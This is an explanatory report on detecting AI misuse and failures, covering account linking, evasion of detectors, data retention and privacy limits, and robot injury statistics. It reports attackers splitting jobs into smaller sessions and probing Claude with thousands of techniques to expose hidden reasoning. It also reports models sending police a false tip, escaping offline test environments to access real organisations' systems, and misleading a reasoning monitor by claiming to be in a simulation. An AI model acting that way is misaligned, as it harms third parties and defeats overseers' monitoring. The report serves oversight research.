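Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and weapons design. Some could not be recognized from any single conversation. One network of dating apps used Claude to play about three quarters of the profiles in its feed, and Claude produced some 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary companion role-play, with nothing to show that the users believed they were talking to real people and were paying to continue.

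Investigators link accounts and sessions by what they have in common, such as servers, reused instructions or timing. In one case, about 70 news sites posed as independent local newsrooms, and some published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced all the sites to one account through their shared hosting.

Linking sessions helps because several weak signs together can be strong evidence. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to a malicious campaign, and that a certain sign is three times as common in malicious sessions as in others. After one session with the sign, the odds that the account is malicious are about 3 in 100,000. Ten such sessions multiply the original odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, which raises the probability to 37 per cent. This calculation assumes that the sign appears independently in each session, which is often untrue.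 A professional security tester, for example, might show the same sign in all ten sessions.

A user's identity can matter more than the request. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs describes a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus. Anthropic found the request suspicious partly because of the institution involved. But links between people can mislead. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group in Russia that was writing software for a military drone swarm, and eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

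Once investigators are confident, they ban the accounts, use the group's habits to build new detections, and share what they know with other companies or the authorities. A ban takes effect immediately but may not last. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says the Chinese company Alibaba was using to collect Claude's answers and train its own models, but the traffic soon moved to a second pool. A ban also can't undo finished work. One user had built a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that runs on local models, so closing the user's account did not affect the platform.

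New detections are harder to get around, but people test them. One AI company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would expose Claude's hidden reasoning, then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. If a detector catches 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, a group that tries 14 variations has about a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Those 14 attempts are much easier to notice if investigators can link them to the same group.

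Others split the work into smaller sessions. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the job this way. A regression test built from earlier misuse can therefore pass while the same people continue the misuse in another form, so it is hard to tell when a fix has been proven to work.

Threat reports give little idea of how common misuse is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month, but a network can be a few people or thousands of accounts. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a single campaign by Alibaba.

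The evidence on detection delays is just as patchy. One activist ran a hacking campaign for a month using credentials stolen from Anthropic's customers, and another group used a victim's credentials for about three weeks. Some of the break-ins in Anthropic's report took only two or three hours, so detecting misuse within days would protect later victims but not the first.

Anthropic has a better chance of catching propaganda, because it may detect an operation while people are still planning it. It stopped several before they had built an audience. Once the material leaves Claude, the company depends on outsiders. For example, it first identified a Russian operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group.

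### Two delays from a developer's own tests

Measuring a detection delay requires knowing when a failure began and when it was detected, and companies seldom publish both dates. Anthropic's failures in 2026 provide two examples, both of which arose in its own tests, not in customers' use.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a case. A filter for harmful content would have little reason to flag the message, which was harmful only because it was false and went to the police.

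*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, finding it in late September or the first week of October. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It was a near miss because no detective spent time on it.

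The other delay was longer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In three cases, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during exercises that should have had no internet connection. The earliest case dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three months.

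The search found all three in a day. The evidence had been in the transcripts since the spring, but nobody had checked whether the tests were reaching the internet until another company's disclosure prompted them to. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

That search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth intrusion, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, seven runs in all, and no others as severe. It reviewed about 1.3 million transcripts for each of those runs, far more than people could have read.

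In the two months before Anthropic discovered the police tip, a developer with Cursor's five-hour cycle could have released nearly 300 new versions of its model.

Neither delay shows how fast Anthropic detects failures in commercial use. The models in the cybersecurity tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that the company applies to released models, so Anthropic might have detected a similar failure sooner if it had happened while a customer was using a model. But Anthropic could search its test transcripts freely, and customers' records are often harder to search.

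Anthropic later tried its monitors on the three intrusions from the July review. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the cybersecurity classifiers of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. But a new offline monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor did not treat the harm as real. Anthropic's own first diagnosis, which it later revised, also relied on such statements. Adding layers of oversight helps less when several of them depend on the same misleading evidence, especially if the system under review wrote it.

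Published lists of failures inherit these gaps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's recent documentation of its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously. METR cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies did not report or did not catch.

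## What privacy and contracts keep out of safety records

After a failure, the company that could fix the fault often can't see the record of it. Typically, one company develops a warehouse robot and its software, an integrator fits it to the site, and an operating company runs the warehouse and employs the people there. In the invented case of the robot that braked late beside a crouching worker, the operating company has the camera footage, the shift roster and the worker's own account. The integrator knows where it drew the safety zones and what speed limits it set. Only the developer can retrain the software that was slow to recognise the worker, but it may have received nothing more than a stop code.

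Each company also has reasons to withhold its records. The footage shows employees, customers' goods and perhaps a blocked aisle that the operating company should have cleared. The developer treats its model as a trade secret, so the other two companies can't check whether an update changed the braking.

Evidence is even more scattered when an incident involves a software agent. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator may need, including the agent's written reasoning, a log of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. The developer usually has the reasoning, but the user may be the only one who knows which accounts the agent could open. A cloud company can also hold some of the evidence. When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, any retained conversations stay in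 Amazon's environment, not Anthropic's. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

European data-protection law reinforces this division. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's instructions. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) makes OpenAI the processor for its business customers and includes abuse monitoring among the permitted purposes. A processor that reuses the data for its own purposes takes on a controller's duties, including having a legal basis for that use. Contracts should therefore settle access for safety investigations in advance, because after an injury the companies may be in court against each other.

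### Cameras in the aisle

Three GDPR principles restrict near-miss recordings. Purpose limitation means an employer who films an aisle to investigate collisions can't simply use the footage to measure how fast people work. Data minimisation means recording no more than the purpose requires, which is hard to judge before an investigator knows which details matter. Storage limitation means deleting the recording once the purpose no longer requires it. European data-protection authorities expect stronger justification for keeping video beyond 72 hours. In the warehouse example, nobody flagged the late braking for five days, so a camera that overwrites its footage after 72 hours would have lost the scene.

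Asking the workers for consent seldom solves the problem, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Companies usually have to rely instead on a legal duty or on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the intrusion. Systematic monitoring often also requires a written assessment of its risks to the people monitored.

In Germany, where employees have elected a works council to represent them, the employer also needs its agreement to use technical devices that monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so a robot that records identifiable people can fall under it. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The United States has no comparable federal privacy statute, although California's privacy law has covered employees since 2023 and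 unionised employers must bargain over hidden cameras.

Workers have good reason to be wary of near-miss video. A clip may show someone crouching in a robot lane or stepping over a barrier to save time. A manager could use it to justify a disciplinary warning, and an insurer could use it to contest an injury claim. The hours of footage around it also show who took a long break. Someone who reports a close call may be drawing attention to a recording of their own mistake.

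If cameras make people stop reporting, much of their benefit disappears. Suppose a warehouse has 100 near misses a year and workers report 30 of them. New cameras capture 30 near misses, whether or not anyone reports them. If workers go on reporting 30 per cent of the other 70, the company learns of 51 in all, a gain of 21. If reporting falls to 10 per cent, it learns of only 37, and two thirds of the gain is gone. (These figures are invented, but a company could measure its own by comparing reports before and after it installs the cameras.)

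US airlines faced a similar problem with flight recorders. In their programmes for analysing routine flight data, agreements with pilots' unions commonly allow only a "gatekeeper" to identify a flight's crew. Federal rules also bar the regulator from using the data to punish crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A works council could insist on the same arrangement for robots. The engineer would see the robot's speed and the worker's distance, and a gatekeeper could ask the worker what happened without passing on the worker's name. Removing names is not enough, because anyone with the shift roster can work out who was in the aisle at 10:14.

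### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

For language models, the customer's contract largely determines what the developer can examine. The table summarises the main terms of two large developers. The business terms come from OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*, both as of November 2026. An API is the interface through which a customer's software uses the model.

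| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on consumers' chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it |
| Training on business data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission |
| Usual retention for business API use | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Not by default, but 30 days for the strongest models |
| Zero-retention contracts | On approval | On approval, with limits for the strongest models |
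| Main safety exception | May withdraw zero retention for a given model and customer to deal with a severe risk | May keep flagged sessions for up to 2 years |

Consumers who allow training leave the longest record. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it keeps their chats for up to five years. It announced this training choice in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, and the choice covers both improving Claude and strengthening its safeguards. One setting therefore controls both uses, at least for chats that no safety system has flagged.

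"Zero retention" has exceptions too. Under such a contract, Anthropic does not store prompts or answers after responding, but it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. If its automated systems flag a session, it may also keep the content. OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for zero retention, and its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. Both exceptions cover only flagged content, so if a failure isn't flagged, the developer has no content to search later, when someone may know better what to look for.

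Some agents leave a fuller record because they can't run without one. Anthropic's Managed Agents, which run on the company's own service, keep transcripts until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI's hosted agents store their working state until deletion. But a customer that builds the same agent on its own servers can have a zero-retention contract. The same failure may therefore leave very different evidence depending on where the agent ran.

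Anthropic tightened its data retention rules on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires data from these and similarly capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. The company says it needs the records to detect misuse that can't be seen in any single request. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can now use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications while the company introduces an alternative. Anthropic may withdraw this concession, for example in response to misuse.

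A strict retention rule can also backfire. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that more companies were looking to open models to keep control of their data. If a company runs such a model on its own machines, the developer receives no records.

### A tenth of the records

Suppose a system handles a billion interactions and is expected to fail seriously in twenty of them, but only a tenth of customers allow the developer to keep records. The developer still has 100 million interactions to learn from. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting Cursor's improvement in accepted edits took about 7,700 edits per group, so 100 million is ample for most questions about capability.

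The expected number of recorded failures falls from twenty to two. If failures occur independently and are spread evenly across customers, the number recorded follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of recording none is

$$P(0)=e^{-2}\approx 13.5\%$$

If every record were available, that chance would be $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. Even a developer that records a failure may not have enough failures on record to recognise a pattern. The chance of having at least three to compare is 32 per cent.

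The loss is worse if the twenty failures have different causes. Each then has a 10 per cent chance of leaving a record, so the developer would expect to learn nothing about eighteen of them. The loss is also worse for misuse that investigators can detect only by connecting accounts at different customers. If each customer decides independently, both accounts in a pair are on record only 1 per cent of the time.

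Real customers don't refuse to share data at random. Banks and hospitals have the strongest reasons to withhold it, and an error there can also do great harm, so the tenth of customers who share may account for less than a tenth of the serious failures. Clustering also matters, because if all twenty failures happen at one customer, the chance of recording none is 90 per cent.

Developers can also find substitutes for capability data more easily than for safety data. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff explaining how they reduced needless refusals without training on users' conversations. They identified the topics users raised, then hired people to write new examples on those topics and generated others artificially. Safety engineers can do something similar once they know what kind of failure to reproduce. But they can't learn from a topic such as "database maintenance"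 that an agent misread a permission and deleted the wrong table.

### Patterns without conversations

Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across millions of chats without having people read them. A small model first describes each chat, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and drops groups with too few chats or users (fewer than 50 chats, for example). A larger model summarises a sample from each remaining group, and a further check screens the summary for private information.

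This works well for common uses and widespread misuse, but it can easily miss a rare failure. With a minimum group size of 50, twenty similar failures would be too few to form their own group. If one of them lands in a group of 10,000 chats and the summarising model reads 50, the model has a 1-in-200 chance of reading it. Investigators also cannot use the summaries to follow one case, since Anthropic says these analyses never examine a specific person's or customer's behaviour.

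Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside institutions use it. Anthropic ran it on about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR. The pilot left out all data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it could not show how agents fail in those customers' systems.

Removing names and grouping chats does not guarantee privacy. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. Their attacker could add conversations to the pool and read the resulting summaries. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker extracted the illness from up to 65 per cent of the target chats, with almost no wrong answers.

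The 65 per cent comes from a version built on Qwen models, with only 1,000 other chats in the pool. Clio's instructions were written for Claude models, which did better. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of illnesses exposed fell from 26 per cent with 1,000 chats to 8 per cent with 10,000 and 2 per cent with 100,000. The last figure is about two of 100 targets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to 7 per cent. The risk to any one person in a large study is probably small, but it isn't zero, and the automated privacy check missed major leaks.

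Anthropic had commissioned an outside audit of its pilot, and the auditors could not re-identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could plant conversations before a study. This objection matters more as Anthropic gives more people access.

### Privacy by added noise

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee in place of a series of filters. The analyst adds random noise to a result so that it would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results $S$, the method $M$ must satisfy

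$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon=1$, including a person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows or planted every other record. Annamalai and colleagues say that URANIA, unlike Clio, analyses chats with formal guarantees.

The added noise again distorts counts of rare failures most. If each person can contribute up to ten interactions to a count, the standard method at $\varepsilon=1$ adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That makes no practical difference to a count of 100 million trips, but a true count of 20 failures could easily come out as 5 or 40. An investigator also can't recover an individual record from the published result, because the method is designed to hide any one person's contribution. Someone with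 authorised access to the raw data would still have to investigate the cause.

### Alarms without evidence

Another approach leaves the conversations with the customer and runs the developer's detector there. OpenAI previewed such a system, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions kept in storage the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and may choose to share the underlying material.

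Anthropic's alternative to compulsory retention, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, works in much the same way. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it entered public beta in November. The system looks for deliberate misuse, stolen credentials, and agents exceeding their users' intentions. When it detects a possible threat, it creates a case file without prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates.

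Both systems leave the investigation to the customer's staff, who know the business and are allowed to read its files. But only the developer can retrain the model, and its staff can't read the evidence. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that under OpenAI's arrangement the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert.

Privacy limits can also slow improvements to the detector itself. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that human reviewers still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under the new system, those reviewers work for the customer. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic will not use the data to train models or classifiers, so a false alarm at one bank won't improve the detector for another unless the first bank chooses to tell Anthropic about it.

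Anyone with the right keys can read the stored conversations, so their protection depends on access controls. Those controls need a security audit, and re-identification tests like the one on Clio are of little use here.

### Thirty days and a hold

The simplest compromise is to keep everything briefly and extend the period when something goes wrong. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that the developer can extend for an investigation, with longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money. Anthropic's rule for its strongest models follows this pattern, and most of the data is deleted after 30 days. By default its staff can't read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

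An investigator who starts before the record is deleted has all of it, which none of the other methods gives the developer. Starting in time is difficult because failures can take months to discover. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false police tip and at least six to find the January intrusion. It could study both because it had kept its own test transcripts. Under a 30-day limit, it would have lost the evidence in both cases unless an automatic flag had preserved it.

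Suppose half of all failures come to light within 60 days, and an undiscovered failure is equally likely to be found on any day. If records are kept for 30 days, only 29 per cent of failures would be found before the records are deleted. Keeping records for 90 days would raise the share to 65 per cent, but it would triple the private material that a thief or a careless employee could expose. Replacing names with codes reduces that exposure but doesn't eliminate it. Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from such data.

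A person's report can also start a hold, without an automatic alarm. The warehouse robot could have a button that lets workers save the last few minutes of sensor data. This would preserve records of close calls that the software didn't detect, provided workers trust the company enough to press the button.

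## How many failures it takes to learn from robots in factories and warehouses

A company can learn how often its robots hurt people, and whether a fix has helped, by counting the failures it has recorded. This is slow if it counts serious injuries, because robots cause so few that even national records take years to accumulate enough cases.

### Seventy-seven accidents in eight years

US employers must notify the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when a work accident causes a death, a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. OSHA then inspects the site or asks the employer to investigate and propose a remedy. About six months later, it publishes the non-fatal cases with a short description of each. OSHA's *2024 Annual Report* counts 9,034 of these severe injury reports for that year.

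Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot-related accidents in reports from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The team read each description for the worker's task, what triggered the accident and what contributed to it. With stationary robots, pinching or pinning was among the most frequent mechanisms, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

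That is fewer than ten accidents a year, or roughly one severe injury report in a thousand. The true number is higher, because the published reports cover only about half of US workers (22 states run their own programmes for private employers) and OSHA acknowledges that some employers don't report. The reports also leave out near misses and cases such as a broken foot that needs only an emergency-room visit.

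### A thousand claims in Ohio

Insurance claims include much milder injuries. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the claims of a state fund that insures about two thirds of Ohio's workers. They looked for words such as "robot", "driverless" and the misspelling "robto", which gave 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers read every candidate and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related.

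Most of these injuries were minor. In 917 claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work, while 159 workers missed at least eight days. Six workers could never work again, and their claims made up about half the total cost.

The data are much better for factories than for warehouses. Fixed robots account for 937 claims and mobile robots for 64, with the rest undetermined. Only four claims came from transportation, warehousing and utilities combined. Most very large employers insure themselves, so their warehouses would not appear in the fund's records.

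Claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed. But they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. The hours that robots run near people would be a better measure of exposure than employee counts. If those hours doubled while claims halved, the risk per hour fell by three quarters. Claims could also have fallen with no improvement in safety if large factories left the state fund to insure themselves. The choice of end year also affects the result, since manufacturing claims dropped from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, when the pandemic shut many factories.

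### Few of these robots could learn

None of these data sets shows which robots used machine learning. Suresh and colleagues recorded whether each robot was mobile, worked with people, stood in a cage and had its power on, but more than half of the claims lacked information even about the cage. The only clear use of machine learning in their study is the software that sorted the injuries into categories.

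The robots in these fatality records were probably simpler than today's learned systems. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths and judged that most involved traditional industrial robots. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary, and the most common types were robots that removed parts from die-casting or injection-moulding machines, robotic forklifts and welding robots. Records like these can show how moving machines injure people, but not how often learned software fails to recognise a person. This report therefore classes such cases as "accidents" rather than AI incidents.

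In 2015, a driverless, laser-guided forklift killed a worker at a water-bottling company, a death that Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*. The forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm, probably because a piece of plastic was stuck to its raised forks. Investigators believe that the worker reached under the forks to remove the plastic without pressing the emergency stop, and that he was outside the sensor's path. With the obstacle gone, the forklift restarted automatically and lowered its forks onto him.

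### A code for robots

All three studies had to identify cases involving robots from written descriptions, because the standard injury codes had no category for robots. Layne believes a keyword search missed some robot deaths. Forklifts have their own code, so OSHA can report 5,186 severe injuries involving forklifts in ten years without reading each description.

Fuller descriptions of deaths can also create false trends. Layne found that maintenance appeared in 42 per cent of the deaths from 1992 to 2004 and 73 per cent from 2005 to 2017. Maintenance may have become more dangerous relative to other work, but the share may also have risen because officials were writing fuller accounts by then.

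The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised the codes, starting with data for 2023. Coders can now list "autonomous or robotic system failure" as a contributing factor and distinguish injuries during normal operation from those during maintenance or malfunction. The National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025) reports that OSHA has also begun to apply the codes to the injury descriptions that employers submit.

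The new category will help, but it covers only failures, and a robot can injure someone while working as its maker intended. The driverless forklift was designed to restart once the obstacle was gone, so a coder classifying the injury could reasonably decide that no system had failed. The category also doesn't separate failures of learned software from failures of sensors. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports. Adding the software version as well would let investigators link an injury to an update.

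### Amazon's disputed numbers

Published injury figures for Amazon's robotic warehouses conflict. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54 per cent more than at its other sites. GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon's warehouses more efficient* gives Amazon's own figures for 2022, in which injuries needing more than first aid were 15 per cent less frequent at robotic sites than at other sites, and injuries causing lost time were 18 per cent less frequent. Amazon did not disclose how many sites of each type it had compared.

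A more recent study suggests that the effect of robots depends on how severe the injury is. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes research by Brad Greenwood, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran, who counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work. Sites with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe ones, such as strains that put someone on lighter duties. Robots had taken over much of the heavy lifting and walking, but the remaining work was more repetitive, and some workers reported that their targets for picking items were two to three times as high as at traditional sites.

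A robotic site can look safer or more dangerous than a traditional one, depending on which injuries are counted. If a traditional site has $L$ severe and $M$ non-severe injuries, a comparable robotic site has $0.6L$ severe and $1.77M$ non-severe injuries. The total is therefore higher at the robotic site whenever $M$ is more than about half of $L$, even though there are fewer severe injuries.

Comparisons with other companies and with earlier years don't settle the matter. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) reports that the injury rate at Amazon's US warehouses in 2024 was 66 per cent higher than at other companies' warehouses. Amazon says its global rate of injuries needing more than first aid has fallen by 43 per cent in six years, and its lost-time injury rate by 70 per cent. Both claims can be true, because a company can improve a great deal and still have a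 higher injury rate than its competitors.

None of these figures separates injuries caused by robots from other injuries. A worker with a sore shoulder from fast picking and a worker struck by a robot each count as one injury. Public records don't show how many hours robots run, but Amazon has that data, since it trains DeepFleet on logs of its robots' movements. It could calculate how many injuries its robots cause per hour of operation, but the rates above are all for workers.

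### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has run for $n$ hours without injuring anyone. Its true injury rate could still be above zero, and statistics can put an upper limit on it. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

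If the rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5 per cent, so statisticians call $3/n$ the 95 per cent upper bound.

Before the fix, the hypothetical fleet of 200 robots braked late once in every 100,000 robot-hours. To show that the new rate is lower, the fleet must run for 300,000 robot-hours without braking late again. It runs 3,200 robot-hours a day, so this takes 94 days, which is why the earlier timetable allowed about three months for proof.

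Severe injuries are rarer than late braking, so fleet size matters much more for measuring their rate. To show that its robots severely injure fewer than one person per 100 million robot-hours, a company needs 300 million hours without a severe injury. The fleet of 200 would take 257 years. A million robots running nonstop would take 300 hours, or less than two weeks, but they would probably injure someone in that time unless their true rate were well below the target. A record with one injury is still useful, but the upper bound on the rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. A second injury raises it to $6.3/n$.

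The rule also assumes that the company hears about every event, but a camera pointed the wrong way can miss some. If the company learns of only 30 per cent, the bound becomes $3/(0.3n)$, or $10/n$, and the 94 days become more than ten months.

Frequent updates to improve capability can also make a safety fix harder to prove, because a clean record is evidence only about the software version that was running at the time. A fleet that receives a new version every two weeks never accumulates 94 days on any one version. Its engineers can pool the hours across versions only if they have good reason to think the updates didn't change the braking.

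### Why 68 accidents are enough, and why they take so long

A fix often reduces a kind of accident without eliminating it, so engineers have to compare the rates before and after. If a fix halves the rate and exposure is the same in both periods, two thirds of the accidents should fall in the period before the fix, compared with half if the fix did nothing. To judge whether the fix worked, engineers need enough accidents to tell two thirds from a half.

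With $p$ as the expected share before the fix, an approximate formula for the total number of accidents is

$$N=\frac{\left(1.96\times\tfrac12+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive, in either direction, to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. With $p=2/3$, the total is about 68 accidents, with about 45 expected before the fix and 23 after it. The most even split of those 68 that would pass the test is 43 to 25.

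Sixty-eight is far fewer than the roughly 15,400 edits needed to detect Cursor's improvement, but robot accidents accumulate much more slowly. The table shows how long it would take to collect enough accidents at the rates Sanders and colleagues found, and how long it would take to collect enough near misses if they were a hundred times as frequent as all 77 accidents.

| True effect of the fix | Events needed before and after | All robots (77 accidents in 8 years) | Mobile robots only (23 in 8 years) | Near misses, if 100 times as frequent |
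|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter fewer | 218 and 164 | 23 years on each side | 76 years on each side | 12 weeks on each side |
| Half as many | 45 and 23 | 4.7 years | 16 years | 17 days |
| Three quarters fewer | 15 and 4 | 1.6 years | 5 years | 6 days |

(The last row is the roughest, because the formula is less accurate for small counts.)

For mobile robots, a fix applied nationwide that halved severe accidents would take more than 30 years to confirm from these reports, and by then the robots in use would all be different ones. A fuller national record would make this faster. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, or about 34 a year. At that rate, 45 accidents take 16 months. But 355 of the 369 were in manufacturing, so such a record would not help a warehouse much.

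### When the comparison misleads

The calculation assumes that one fix could affect all 77 accidents, in every workplace on the same day. A real fix usually addresses one mechanism. If it eliminates the cause of one accident in ten, the total falls by only 10 per cent, and detecting that drop would take about 155 years of records before the fix and another 155 after it. Counting only the accidents with that mechanism works much better. Six before the fix and none after would pass the test, because a useless fix would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, only 3 per cent of the time. At about one such accident a year, this would take roughly six years before the fix and six after. This method needs accident descriptions good enough to identify the mechanism, which is why Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured ones.

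Accidents also cluster, because a badly trained shift or a faulty batch of sensors can cause several. The count then varies more than the formula assumes. Suresh and colleagues found this extra variation in Ohio, where annual claims ranged from 29 to 90, and they chose a statistical model that allows for it. If the variance is twice what independent accidents would produce, a company needs about twice as many accidents, or 136 instead of 68.

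The choice of the "before" period can make a useless fix look effective. Companies tend to act after a bad year. A site that averages four accidents a year and installs a fix after a year with eight will probably see about half as many the next year, even if the fix does nothing. Comparing the site with similar sites that did not get the fix helps guard against this error, as does using several earlier years as the baseline.

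### How many near misses for each injury

Counting near misses could shorten the wait from years to weeks. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, estimated that for every serious injury there are 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Bird drew on about 1.75 million accident reports, but the records behind Heinrich's figures are lost. The factor of 100 in the table is cautious compared with either estimate.

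Neither estimate is about robots. The robot studies by Layne, by Sanders and colleagues and by Suresh and colleagues include only cases in which someone was killed or injured, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio for near misses. In the Ohio claims, minor injuries outnumbered more serious ones by 5.8 to one, but that ratio depends on drawing the line at eight days off work. Near-miss counts depend even more on definitions. A warehouse might log thousands of near misses for each injury if it counts every robot passing within two metres of a person, but a few dozen if it counts only passes within ten centimetres.

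The exact ratio would not matter much if it stayed constant, because if near misses halved, injuries would too. Critics of Heinrich doubt that it does, since minor and severe events often have different causes. The study of Amazon's sites supports them, at least for minor injuries. Severe injuries fell by 40 per cent while non-severe ones rose by 77 per cent, so a manager who used strains to predict broken bones would have expected a rise instead of a fall.

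The Ohio claims offer similar evidence that falls are probably worse than most robot-related injuries, though a few costly cases exaggerate the difference. Falls made up 10.6 per cent of claims but 29.5 per cent of costs, and five falls in construction accounted for about half the cost of all 114 falls. Without those five, the average fall still cost about 1.6 times as much as the average claim.

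The argument for learning from near misses still holds, but for fewer cases. Drupsteen and colleagues assume that near misses and accidents begin with similar failures. That is plausible when both follow the same sequence of events and differ only in the last step, as when a worker leans out of a robot's way. It is much less plausible that a strained wrist and a crushed foot begin with similar failures.

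### Choosing near misses by their mechanism

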